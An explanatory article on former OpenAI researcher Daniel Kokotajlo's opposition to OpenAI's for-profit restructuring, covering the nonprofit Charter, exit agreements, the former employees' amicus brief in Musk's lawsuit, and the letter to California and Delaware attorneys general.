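# Daniel Kokotajlo's opposition to OpenAI's for-profit conversion

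## OpenAI's nonprofit structure and Kokotajlo's departure, 2015 to 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo is an AI researcher who worked on governance at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, from 2022 to 2024. He now leads the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that forecasts the effects of AI. In April 2025 he opposed OpenAI's plan to remove its business from the control of the nonprofit that had started it, joining a proposed court brief by twelve former employees in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company and an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, *Not for Private Gain* (2025). OpenAI dropped the plan on 5 May 2025 (O'Brien and Beaty, *OpenAI's CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*, 2025). In October 2025 it completed a different restructuring, which made the business a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose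 directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. The nonprofit can still choose those directors and halt a model's release on safety grounds, but it no longer runs the business. According to Not for Private Gain's *November update*, it also lost the right to govern the most advanced AI once OpenAI builds it. The verdict in Musk's lawsuit came in May 2026.

### The nonprofit and its Charter

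OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its founders, among them Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Musk, worried that Google, which owned the leading AI laboratory, would be the first to build artificial general intelligence and would answer to its shareholders for how it used the technology. The founding announcement, *Introducing OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2015), described the goal as advancing digital intelligence for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Backers pledged $1 billion, but *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* (OpenAI, 2024) put the cash donations received at $137 million, plus some computing credits.

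An American charity of this kind has no owners. Its directors owe their duty to the purpose written in its founding papers, and state attorneys general can enforce that duty. OpenAI's Articles of Incorporation, quoted in *Not for Private Gain*, give the purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" and rule out "the private gain of any person". Building the technology is one way to serve that purpose, but *Not for Private Gain* does not treat it as the purpose itself. On that reading, a charity with these articles could in principle fulfil them by helping someone else build it.

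OpenAI had said much the same in its Charter, the statement of principles it published in 2018. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It also wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others reach that goal. A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act in someone else's interest.

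The Charter's most unusual promise is the stop-and-assist clause. OpenAI feared that the late stages of AGI development might become a race with no time for safety precautions. If "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI" before OpenAI does, the company therefore commits "to stop competing with and start assisting this project". It left the details to case-by-case agreements but said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

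OpenAI's charter doesn't name anyone to decide whether a rival is safety-conscious or how close it is to building AGI, so in practice whoever governs OpenAI decides. The charter also includes an argument for racing, a few lines after the promise to stop. Under "Technical leadership", OpenAI wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocacy alone would not be enough.

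### The capped-profit company

By 2019 OpenAI had concluded that donations would not pay for the computing power it wanted. It estimated then that AGI would cost on the order of $10 billion. In a 2023 remark that the April letter quotes, Altman said the organisation needed "some of the benefits of capitalism, but not too much".

The solution was a for-profit subsidiary, which OpenAI (2019) announced in *OpenAI LP* on 11 March of that year. Investors and employees could hold stakes in it, but their returns were capped. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected lower multiples in later rounds. Very few investments return a hundredfold, so the cap would matter mainly if AGI produced wealth on the scale OpenAI was predicting, "orders of magnitude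 more value" than it would owe its investors and staff.

The nonprofit controlled the subsidiary as its general partner, with the power to manage it, while investors and employees were limited partners. All limited partners signed agreements that the subsidiary's obligation to the Charter came first, even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake. These agreements gave the Charter contractual backing that publishing it online would not have provided. OpenAI also allowed only a minority of directors to hold stakes, and barred those who did from voting where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. The rule had practical relevance because the investors OpenAI named in the announcement included the charitable foundation of Reid Hoffman, who sat on the board.

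OpenAI wrote in the announcement that it might update the arrangement as the world changed. It added that it was committed to the mission "legally and personally", however the world evolved. Both sides of the later dispute could cite this passage in their favor.

Four years on, OpenAI was still presenting the structure as a strength. In May 2023 Altman, in *Testimony of Sam Altman before the US Senate*, set out five provisions:

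1. The principal entity is the nonprofit, a public charity.
2. The for-profit operations sit under a subsidiary that the nonprofit fully controls, and profit caps apply to them.
3. Each director must act for the nonprofit's mission, "safe AGI that is broadly beneficial". The principal beneficiary is humanity and not OpenAI's investors.
4. A majority of the board is independent, and independent directors hold no equity in OpenAI.
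5. Binding legal commitments cap the profits of investors and employees, and the nonprofit keeps the rest.

The April letter also attributes to Altman the statement that AGI technologies "are explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". On that basis, the nonprofit would hold both the technology and the surplus profits from it.

Six months after the testimony, the board fired Altman. He returned within days, and three directors who focused on AGI safety lost their seats. Kokotajlo was working at the company at the time.

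### Kokotajlo's resignation

Kokotajlo quit in April 2024. In an email to his team, which the New York Times reported that June in an article the NZ Herald reprinted, he wrote that he no longer trusted the company to "behave responsibly" as it came closer to building AI as capable as people. "The world isn't ready, and we aren't ready," he wrote, and he feared the company was "rushing forward regardless and rationalising our actions". By his account, he had raised his concerns with Altman, who claimed to agree, but little changed afterward. On his page at LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, he wrote that he quit because he had lost confidence that OpenAI "would behave responsibly around the time of AGI", a line Gizmodo's *Daniel Kokotajlo* quotes. He was judging how the company would act later, under pressure, rather than accusing it of a particular breach.

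Kokotajlo told Fortune in an interview published on 26 August as *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that his doubts predated the board crisis and that he regretted not leaving sooner. He said the removal of the safety-focused directors "sort of sealed the deal". Since then, it had felt to him as if Altman and Brockman, OpenAI's president, were "consolidating power", though he said he had no access to what went on behind the scenes. He described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said the communications and lobbying departments had increasing influence over what could be published. By his count, about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained.

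The count is Kokotajlo's own, and he could not say why each of the others had left. He also told Goldman that some of those who stayed had found other teams where they could do similar work. In a statement Fortune added the next day, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems". Goldman also noted that prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun thought concern about AGI risk was overblown. Kokotajlo thought OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI, but if these researchers are right that it is decades off, the departures matter much less than he believed.

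In the interview, Kokotajlo said it was unsurprising that AI companies decide it would be good for humanity if they themselves won the race to AGI, because "that's the conclusion that is incentivized." OpenAI had designed its profit cap and nonprofit board to check that kind of incentive, though Kokotajlo did not connect his remark to the company's structure.

### The exit papers

When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign its standard paperwork for departing staff. The paperwork included a non-disparagement clause, which barred signers from criticizing the company, and anyone who refused to sign stood to lose their vested equity, which they had already earned. Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist who had seen the agreement, reported in May 2024 that the restriction lasted for life and that even acknowledging the agreement violated it; the software developer Simon Willison reproduces the passage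 on his blog. According to TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* (2024), he risked approximately $2 million in equity for what he called the "freedom to speak up".

Altman responded to Piper's report within days. In a post quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, but that the provision should never have been in any document. He said he had not known about it and should have. OpenAI then told former employees in a memo that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed, and that it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms. CNBC saw the memo, and the LessWrong post *OpenAI Fallout* excerpts it.

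Kokotajlo kept both his equity and his freedom to criticise OpenAI, although he was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted as an employee. The change probably mattered more for colleagues who had signed, because they could now criticise the company publicly without risking their savings.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Kokotajlo was one of seven who signed by name, two of whom came from Google DeepMind. The other six, all from OpenAI, signed anonymously. Three senior figures in the field, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the text.

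The signatories asked AI companies for four commitments. Companies should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or withhold vested money to punish such criticism. They should set up an anonymous way for staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body. They should support a culture of open criticism, with trade secrets protected. They should not retaliate against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. The signatories argued that existing whistleblower law was inadequate because it covers illegal acts, and much of what worried them was legal.

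The whistleblowers described no specific incident. The technology newsletter Platformer noted this in *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* and described the letter as part of a pattern also seen at Meta, Google and Twitter, in which companies hire idealists to build safeguards, then underfund their teams once commercial incentives take over.

Part of the letter is in tension with the position Kokotajlo took ten months later. The signatories wrote that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight, and they doubted that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" were enough to change that. OpenAI's nonprofit board was the best-known such structure in the industry. The two positions do not contradict each other outright, since a safeguard can be insufficient and still worth keeping. The signatories' larger complaint was the lack of effective government oversight,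 and a charity at least answers to an attorney general. Still, anyone who wants to present Kokotajlo as a long-standing believer in OpenAI's structure has to account for his signing that statement.

His other public statements in 2024 also suggest that he favoured government regulation. In August he and William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher, wrote a letter criticising the company's opposition to SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful AI models. In a passage quoted by The Decoder, they wrote that they had resigned from OpenAI because they "lost trust that it would safely, honestly, and responsibly develop" its AI. Kokotajlo told Goldman that OpenAI's stance was "in some sense" a betrayal of the plan as of 2022, under which the companies' voluntary commitments were to become a template for legislation.

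### The December 2024 plan

While Kokotajlo was arguing about safety and whistleblowing, OpenAI was preparing to change its structure. Altman confirmed in the autumn of 2024 that the company was considering a reorganisation. On 12 October, Fortune (2024) carried an Associated Press report in which Jill Horwitz, a professor of law and medicine at UCLA who had studied OpenAI, described a rule that would apply to any such change. She said that when the two sides of a venture between a nonprofit and a for-profit conflict, the charitable purpose must always win. She said the board is the first to be responsible for enforcing this, "and then the regulators and the court".

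OpenAI published its plan on 27 December. The for-profit arm would become a Delaware PBC with ordinary shares, and would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would no longer run the company that was building AGI. It would exchange its interest in the old company for shares in the new one, at a value set by independent financial advisers, and then hire its own leadership and staff to pursue charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. OpenAI predicted that the nonprofit would be among the best-resourced in history.

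The main reason OpenAI gave was its need for capital. The $10 billion figure from 2019 had turned out to be far too low, and the company pointed to the hundreds of billions that large firms were now investing in AI. It wrote that investors wanted to back OpenAI but at this scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". OpenAI also complained that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those who financed the mission, and made it hard for the nonprofit to do much besides control the for-profit. However, OpenAI had designed the structure to keep investors' interests subordinate, and Altman had praised this in the Senate nineteen months earlier.

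OpenAI was under real financial pressure to restructure, partly because of terms it had agreed to with investors. In its last two funding rounds, the company reportedly gave investors the right to claw back $26.6 billion if it did not shed its nonprofit controls by certain deadlines, according to Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) likewise described tens of billions of dollars, including money from a round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank, as contingent on a restructuring. These terms explain why OpenAI was in a hurry, but they are weaker evidence that investors would have refused to keep funding the company on the terms they had accepted since 2019.

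OpenAI did not say in the announcement what would happen to the profit cap, though ordinary shares in a PBC have no such limit. It also did not mention the Charter, leaving open whether the new company would honour its stop-and-assist clause.

Former employees objected within a day. The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024) reported that Miles Brundage, who had advised the company on AI policy, warned of "red flags". He worried that a separate, wealthy nonprofit would give the PBC room to become a "normal company", when he thought the original mission should apply precisely to decisions about pricing and safety. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems until he resigned in May 2024, also criticised the plan.

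Kokotajlo himself said little publicly about the restructuring in these months. Neither his August interview with Fortune nor the TIME profile of September 2024 mentions it, and his case against the plan appears in the joint documents of April 2025. He came closest on his own in the profile, where he told TIME that he was deeply worried about AGI, both for its catastrophic risks and for the power it would concentrate in the hands of whoever controlled it. Together with his belief that AGI was close, these worries make the question of who runs OpenAI urgent, but he did not state that conclusion. *AI 2027*, the scenario his group published in April 2025, does not state it either. In the scenario, AI agents surpass humans at everything around the end of 2027. It follows the consequences through the economy, domestic politics and relations between states, and OpenAI's corporate form is not its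 subject.

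## The former employees' brief in Musk's lawsuit, April 2025

Kokotajlo first joined a public argument against the December 2024 plan through Musk's federal lawsuit against OpenAI, known as *Musk v. Altman* or *Musk v. OpenAI*. The lawsuit, then eight months old, let twelve former employees, including Kokotajlo, object to the restructuring. Much of their argument concerned what OpenAI had promised its staff, but the court had to decide what OpenAI owed Musk.

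### Musk's claims and the refused injunction

Musk filed his complaint in August 2024 and expanded it in November to 26 claims. He alleged that Altman and Brockman had persuaded him to fund OpenAI by promising it would put people ahead of profit, and had then built a for-profit business with Microsoft. Nobody disputed that he had given more than $44 million, only whether the money came with enforceable conditions. If his gifts created a charitable trust, which obliges whoever holds the money to use it for a stated charitable purpose, turning OpenAI into a for-profit might breach that trust.

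Musk asked for a preliminary injunction to stop the restructuring until trial. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused on 4 March 2025, in her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). Musk had no contract or deed of gift, only emails and social media posts. In September 2017, for example, he had threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless its leaders committed to keeping it a nonprofit, and Altman had replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. The judge found the emails "highly suggestive", but OpenAI had evidence that Musk himself had considered turning it into a for-profit. She rated his chance of success on this claim "a toss-up", which was not enough for a type of injunction that courts rarely grant.

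She wrote that if a trust existed, preventing its breach would be in the public interest, and she agreed that the public suffers irreparable harm when its money pays for a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit. She offered an early trial on that claim in the autumn of 2025. By April, a jury trial was set for spring 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI restructure* (2025).

Some opponents of the restructuring took her remarks as encouragement. *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by a non-lawyer, warned against this because each favourable remark depended on Musk first proving that a trust existed. The order's wording supports that reading. This condition was awkward for the former employees because promises made to staff would not show what OpenAI had promised Musk.

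OpenAI and Microsoft had meanwhile asked the judge to dismiss Musk's claims without a trial. The former employees addressed their brief to those motions.

### The twelve and their lawyer

On 11 April 2025 Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor and the founder of Creative Commons, asked the court to accept an amicus brief, a filing by people who are not parties to a case but want to help the court decide it. He represented Kokotajlo and eleven others: William Saunders, Jacob Hilton, Steven Adler, Gretchen Krueger, Girish Sastry, Todor Markov, Jeffrey Wu, Richard Ngo, Carroll Wainwright, Rosemary Campbell and Neil Chowdhury. They had worked at OpenAI at various times between 2018 and 2024. Most had held jobs in AI safety, alignment research or policy, according to Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*. (Alignment research is work on making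 AI systems do what people intend.)

The description of the brief below is based on press accounts, several of which quote it. The accounts attribute its arguments to the group and list Kokotajlo as one of the twelve former employees.

### What OpenAI told its recruits

The group said that OpenAI's executives had repeatedly stressed the importance of the nonprofit's oversight, and that many employees had joined because its mission inspired them, Reuters reported. Firstpost's *Ex-OpenAI staffers side with Elon Musk over firm's for-profit transition, file lawsuit* (2025) describes a company-wide meeting in late 2020, cited in the brief, at which Altman reportedly told staff that the nonprofit's governance was critical to putting safety and broad benefits ahead of short-term gains. Some recruits had turned down offers from Google and Anthropic because they trusted the nonprofit's oversight,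 according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*.

Turning down a job offer is fairly good evidence of reliance, and better evidence than a memory of having felt inspired, because it means giving something up. Still, these accounts came from only twelve people at a company that employed thousands, and all twelve had left and now opposed the plan. Most of them had worked on safety or policy, where a recruit would be especially likely to care who controlled the company. Their experience may be weak evidence of why a typical engineer joined.

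The group cited this reliance in accusing OpenAI of bad faith. Lessig wrote that the conversion would "breach the trust of employees, donors, and other stakeholders" who had supported OpenAI because of its commitments (quoted in NBC San Diego, *Ex-OpenAI staffers support Musk's case against startup's effort to transform*). This would be hard to sustain as a legal claim. People who take a job partly because of a company's structure do not usually gain a right to keep it, and OpenAI had said in 2019 that it might update the arrangement. The nonprofit's directors also owed their duty to humanity, so they could in principle fulfil it while disappointing the staff.

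The promises are more useful as evidence of what OpenAI thought its mission required. If executives spent years telling recruits that nonprofit control was essential, it is harder for the company to argue that the mission doesn't need it. The former employees went further and argued that a nonprofit that agreed to give up its controlling role would "fundamentally violate its mission". They used "control" to mean the power to run the business, which the December 2024 plan would have given to the PBC. OpenAI responded, according to Reuters' summary, that the nonprofit would keep a stake that would grow with the company and give it substantial resources for its mission. As a wealthy shareholder, the nonprofit could fund safety research, but it could not order the company to delay a product.

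### A company that is behind

The group ended its argument with the Charter's stop-and-assist clause. After the restructuring, they wrote, OpenAI "can no longer credibly commit" to helping a rival that is ahead. The Decoder quotes them as writing that shareholders would want the company to "race ahead to catch up, potentially cutting corners on safety to do so".

An example with invented figures shows how this could happen. Suppose a careful rival has a 60 percent chance of building AGI first, within two years, and OpenAI has a 20 percent chance. Getting there first is worth $1 trillion to a company's shareholders. If OpenAI stops and lends the rival its researchers and computers, its own shareholders are paid $50 billion. If it keeps going, they have a 20 percent chance of $1 trillion, which is worth $200 billion on average. But the race also leads both companies to skip safety tests, which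 raises the chance of a catastrophe from 5 to 10 percent.

Directors who answer only to a charitable purpose would look mainly at the risk of catastrophe, and they would stop. Shareholders would lose $150 billion by stopping. A catastrophe would hurt them too, but most of the harm would fall on other people. The directors of a PBC would have to weigh both considerations, and the law would allow them to stop. But *Not for Private Gain* points out that only shareholders could sue them for getting the balance wrong. The rival would know all this in advance. It could slow down for safety tests if it trusted OpenAI to stop, but it would have a reason to hurry too if it doubted OpenAI's promise.

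The result depends on how much the rival offers. If it offered OpenAI's shareholders 40 percent of its winnings, that share would be worth $240 billion on average, and the shareholders would gain if OpenAI stopped. So a company run for shareholders might well assist a rival that paid enough, but the Charter does not make payment a condition of stopping.

Nonprofit control would not guarantee that OpenAI would keep its promise either, because the board could decide that the rival was not safety-conscious. Employees with equity could also resist a decision to stop, much as employees had resisted the nonprofit board's firing of Altman in 2023. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of legal developments, the Harvard Law Review recalled that Microsoft and an irreplaceable workforce had got him reinstated, and suggested that OpenAI "may already have drifted substantially from its initial commitments".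 The former employees had a good argument that the plan would make the promise less believable, but it is much less clear how believable the promise was to begin with.

### Markov's declaration

Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, used the harshest language in the filing. In his own three-page declaration, he called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about his part in the non-disparagement agreements. The Decoder wrote that Altman had denied knowing about the terms before documents bearing his signature surfaced. Markov concluded that Altman was probably also lying about other important matters, including OpenAI's commitment to the Charter. Goldman reported that Markov came to see the Charter as a "smoke screen" that attracted idealistic staff while providing "no real check on OpenAI's growth".

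Markov made these accusations, not Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo had lost confidence in OpenAI's future conduct, but that does not mean he believed the Charter was a deception from the start.

Markov also infers a lot from the exit agreements. Dishonesty about them is a reason to doubt Altman's word on other subjects, but it does not establish what he thought about the Charter. Markov's inference is also in tension with the group's case, because if the Charter never restrained OpenAI, the company would seem to lose little by weakening the body responsible for it. A possible answer is that a duty still binds people who act in bad faith, so long as someone else can enforce it.

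Markov worked for an OpenAI competitor, but he told Goldman that a large part of his life savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won.

He also denied that the filing was an endorsement of Musk. He wrote on X that the nonprofit needed to keep control of the for-profit, and that this had "everything to do with the public interest". The former employees did file in support of Musk's opposition to the motions to dismiss. But Musk owned a competing AI company, xAI, and in February 2025 he had led a group that offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets. The twelve former employees' reasons for wanting his claim to succeed would have counted equally against that bid, because accepting it would have transferred control of the business from the nonprofit to Musk's group.

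### The comparison with Anthropic

OpenAI did not comment directly on the allegations about Altman. In a statement carried by NBC San Diego, it said that "our nonprofit isn't going anywhere and our mission will remain the same". It added that other AI laboratories had the same PBC structure, including xAI and Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work".

The former employees objected that the nonprofit would stop running the business, not that it would disappear, so the assurance about the nonprofit did not address their complaint.

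The point about Anthropic was more effective, because Markov was asking a court to help keep OpenAI from adopting a form of company that he had chosen to work for. OpenAI made the comparison again later in April, when *Not for Private Gain* appeared. The letter's organisers replied that none of its signatories from OpenAI worked at Anthropic (Goldman, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*). That rebutted the suggestion of hypocrisy for Kokotajlo and the other signatories, but it did not show why a PBC should be acceptable at one company and dangerous at another.

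The letter's second note offers an answer to the comparison with Anthropic. Its signatories, including Kokotajlo, argued that OpenAI had committed itself to "a higher standard" in its founding papers and public statements, and had repeatedly benefited from being a charity. They said it should not be free to drop that structure under the kind of pressure the structure was meant to resist. They did not claim that a commercial company could never build AGI responsibly. On this view, Anthropic is not a relevant comparison because it did not make OpenAI's promises.

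This works well for the brief's argument about promises, but its argument about racing is not specific to OpenAI. If shareholders make it hard for a company to stop when it is behind, they do so at Anthropic and xAI too, whatever those companies told their recruits. A signatory who accepts that argument has reason to worry about every investor-owned laboratory. Preserving one nonprofit would then be only a partial remedy, which is consistent with the doubts about corporate structures that Kokotajlo endorsed in 2024.

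### Why the judge refused the brief

Gonzalez Rogers (2025) rejected the brief on 1 May, in a footnote to *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*. She wrote that the brief "contains factual assertions" and did not help the court understand the legal issues in the motions before it.

In a motion to dismiss, the defendants argue that the claims would fail in law even if everything the plaintiff alleged were true, as Piedmont Exedra's *Judge's ruling gives Musk green light to press forward* explains. The judge therefore takes the complaint's facts as given at that stage, so evidence that a researcher turned down Google because of the nonprofit could not change the ruling, however accurate it was. That evidence would belong at trial, where one side can call the researcher as a witness and the other can cross-examine. Nothing in the footnote suggests that the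 judge disbelieved the former employees.

Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns on AI policy, had more success with a brief it filed without Kokotajlo on 27 December 2024. In Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024), its lawyer Tyler Whitmer, who later signed the April letter, supported Musk's request to halt the restructuring. OpenAI and Microsoft did not consent to the filing. According to *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, the judge accepted it anyway, along with a brief from Delaware's attorney general.

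Much of Encode's case resembled the one the former employees made four months later. Encode pointed out that under Delaware law the directors of a PBC owe no duty to the public, and asked how a company that must seek returns for investors could "legally" stop and assist a competitor. The former employees' claim that the promise would lack credibility is easier to defend, because directors who may balance profit against a public benefit have some legal room to stop. Encode also had telling evidence in an October 2022 text message, published by OpenAI itself, in which Altman wrote that the capped-profit structure "lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety". In the worked case above, a board with that power could remove the shareholders' reason to keep racing. Encode argued that the nonprofit would lose that power under the new plan. The press release announcing the brief (Encode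 2024) quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said that the board was giving up "its own reason for existing".

The judge probably treated the two briefs differently because each group chose a different motion. A judge considering an injunction must decide whether it would serve the public interest, and Encode addressed that question directly. By April, the judge had already ruled on the injunction. This explanation is inferred from her orders, since she did not compare the two briefs herself. Commenters on internet forums offered other opinions, including that the former employees were trying to get around the rules of evidence, but her footnote contains no such accusation.

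The rest of the order partly favored Musk, allowing five claims against OpenAI and its leaders to proceed, including fraud, breach of an implied contract and breach of charitable trust. Eugene Volokh, who had served as local counsel on the former employees' brief, stressed in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Elon Musk's Case Against OpenAI Can Go Forward, as to Some Claims* (2025) that the court had considered only whether Musk's allegations were plausible. Whether OpenAI had broken a promise was still undecided.

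Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the false advertising claim because Musk had helped write the public statements he complained about, and so could not show that they had misled him. The former employees said they had relied on what OpenAI's leaders told them, but they were not plaintiffs. She also confirmed that Musk could not sue on OpenAI's behalf, since he was no longer a member of the organisation. His charitable trust claim went forward because of his donations, and its outcome would depend on what OpenAI had told him. A state attorney general can enforce a charity's purpose without having received any promise. Kokotajlo and four others among the former employees had already taken their objections to two attorneys general, in the letter published on 23 April.

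## The letter to the attorneys general and OpenAI's revised plan, April to September 2025

OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with assets in California, so the attorneys general of both states, Kathleen Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California, had authority over it. In *Not for Private Gain*, Kokotajlo and his co-signers relied on *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 case in which Delaware's Supreme Court gave the attorney general the burden of protecting a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are the public.

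The two officials also had practical leverage. Goldman reported that OpenAI needed approval from both of them, and that it had to finish restructuring by the end of 2025 to receive the full $40 billion from a funding round led by SoftBank. Both offices were already looking into the plan, according to journalist Garrison Lovely's newsletter, Obsolete. Jennings had pledged to protect "OpenAI's mission and its obligations to the public", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification*. Bonta's office had just refused to let Musk sue in California's name, noting his financial interest through xAI.

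The December 2024 plan would have ended this supervision of the business, because the attorneys general had authority over the company only through the nonprofit that managed it. If a PBC ran the business without the nonprofit, only shareholders could sue over how it balanced competing interests, and they usually have reason to want more profit. So the signatories were asking Bonta and Jennings to defend their own offices' authority as well as OpenAI's mission.

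### Who wrote and signed the letter

The main authors were Page Hedley, a lawyer who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018; Sunny Gandhi of Encode; and Tyler Whitmer, who had represented Encode in Musk's case. They sent the letter to the attorneys general on 17 April 2025 and delivered it to OpenAI's board the following Tuesday, NBC DFW reported.

Ten of the letter's signatories, including Kokotajlo and Hedley, had worked at OpenAI. Other signatories included the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, and several law professors and advocacy groups. Some added their own statements, which Kokotajlo did not sign. Hinton welcomed an effort to hold OpenAI to its mission "that does not involve Elon Musk", and the former OpenAI researcher Nisan Stiennon wrote that the company "may one day build technology that could get us all killed".

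### The charitable purpose and six safeguards

The signatories first distinguished building AGI from making sure that it benefits humanity. Brockman had made the same distinction in a 2019 podcast, saying of AGI that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". On this reading, a restructuring that helps OpenAI build AGI sooner is justified only if it also serves humanity better. The signatories again cited *Oberly* for the principles that directors of a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance it, and that a decision that clearly threatens the purpose is outside the charity's legal powers, even if disinterested directors approve it. They argued that giving up control of OpenAI's business was such a decision.

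To show what would be lost, they listed six safeguards, most of which Altman had described to the Senate in 2023.

| Safeguard | Existing structure | December 2024 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Profit comes second to the charitable purpose | Yes | No |
| Leaders owe a duty to that purpose, which attorneys general can enforce | Yes | No |
| A cap limits investors' profits, and the nonprofit owns the rest | Yes | Reportedly no |
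| A majority of the board is independent | Yes | Unknown |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Yes | No by default |
| The stop-and-assist clause applies | Yes | Unknown |

The first two losses follow from the legal form of a PBC. The other four entries partly reflect OpenAI's silence. It had not said whether the profit cap would survive, though press reports described recent investments as conditional on its removal. It had not promised the PBC a majority-independent board, and reports conflicted over whether Altman would receive shares. (He denied a rumour that he would get 7 percent.)

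Ownership of AGI may have been the largest item. OpenAI's contract gave Microsoft no rights to AGI, so the nonprofit could have offered subsidised access to it or even handed it to a government body. Under the December plan, AGI would presumably belong to the PBC and its investors. The signatories argued that a PBC could easily abandon the stop-and-assist clause later, even if it promised to keep it.

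One objection is that all six safeguards were in place while OpenAI did the things its critics complained about, such as pressing departing staff to sign the exit papers. The signatories replied in a footnote that when a company breaks an enforceable commitment, "the answer is to enforce it". That is reasonable, but it relies heavily on the two attorneys general, elected officials with many other duties. The signatories also conceded that the safeguards had apparently not stopped OpenAI's management from trying to remove those protections.

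### Why a higher price would not help

Two weeks earlier, a coalition of California nonprofits, foundations and labour groups had petitioned Bonta about the restructuring. Goldman said the coalition was focused on making sure the nonprofit received fair value for what it gave up. Kokotajlo and his co-signers thought no price could be fair. Charitable assets have to serve the charity's own purpose, and they argued that no sum would buy the nonprofit as much influence over AGI as it already had. They compared the plan to a nonprofit for safe nuclear technology selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works.

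The signatories' closest precedent was a 2002 case in which Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court to stop a charitable trust from selling its controlling stake in the chocolate company Hershey Foods. The court found that even a premium for control would be inadequate. The ruling does not bind courts in Delaware or California, and the signatories called it only instructive.

They also pointed out that OpenAI had not offered to pay for control. The plan promised a very rich charity, but the nonprofit already owned that wealth and would only hold it in another form.

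Lovely, who was broadly sympathetic to the letter, suggested that a sale might serve the mission in one case. If OpenAI slows down for safety, other companies can overtake it, so a truly independent nonprofit with $150 billion might do more good by lobbying for binding rules on every laboratory. Someone with Kokotajlo's views on regulation would have to take that argument seriously. But OpenAI was not proposing to spend the money that way, and the lobbying would have required a board willing to support rules that limited the nonprofit's largest investment.

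The signatories asked the attorneys general to put 13 questions to OpenAI, stop the restructuring and preserve the six safeguards. They also wanted a stronger board, with most directors free of any financial interest in the company and enough staff to oversee a business valued at $300 billion. They called for the removal of any director found to have undermined the integrity of the board's decision on the restructuring.

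### OpenAI's defence

On 5 May, less than two weeks after the letter became public, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Board chair Bret Taylor credited conversations with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. He did not mention the letter, so its influence on the decision cannot be measured.

The for-profit company would still become a PBC. Altman told employees that the profit cap had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but not in a world with many AGI companies. Everyone would hold ordinary stock instead. He also described the mission differently from his critics, treating raising money and selling a popular product as ways of carrying it out. Some people in OpenAI's early days, he wrote, had thought that only a trusted few should have AI. He now wanted to put it in everyone's hands, which would take hundreds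 of billions of dollars and perhaps eventually trillions.

OpenAI's lawyers set out the fullest defence in a letter to Bonta on 15 May, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025). They were answering the California coalition, not the letter Kokotajlo had signed, but much of their reasoning applies to both. They wrote that computing costs had grown sharply. GPT-3, released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two years earlier. Meta planned to spend as much as $65 billion on AI in 2025, and Google $75 billion. Rivals could also offer researchers ordinary shares, while OpenAI could offer only capped interests, which were unfamiliar. The lawyers said many potential investors had declined for this reason, and those who did invest had attached conditions. They argued that if OpenAI fell behind, AGI might end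 up with companies that had no charitable mission.

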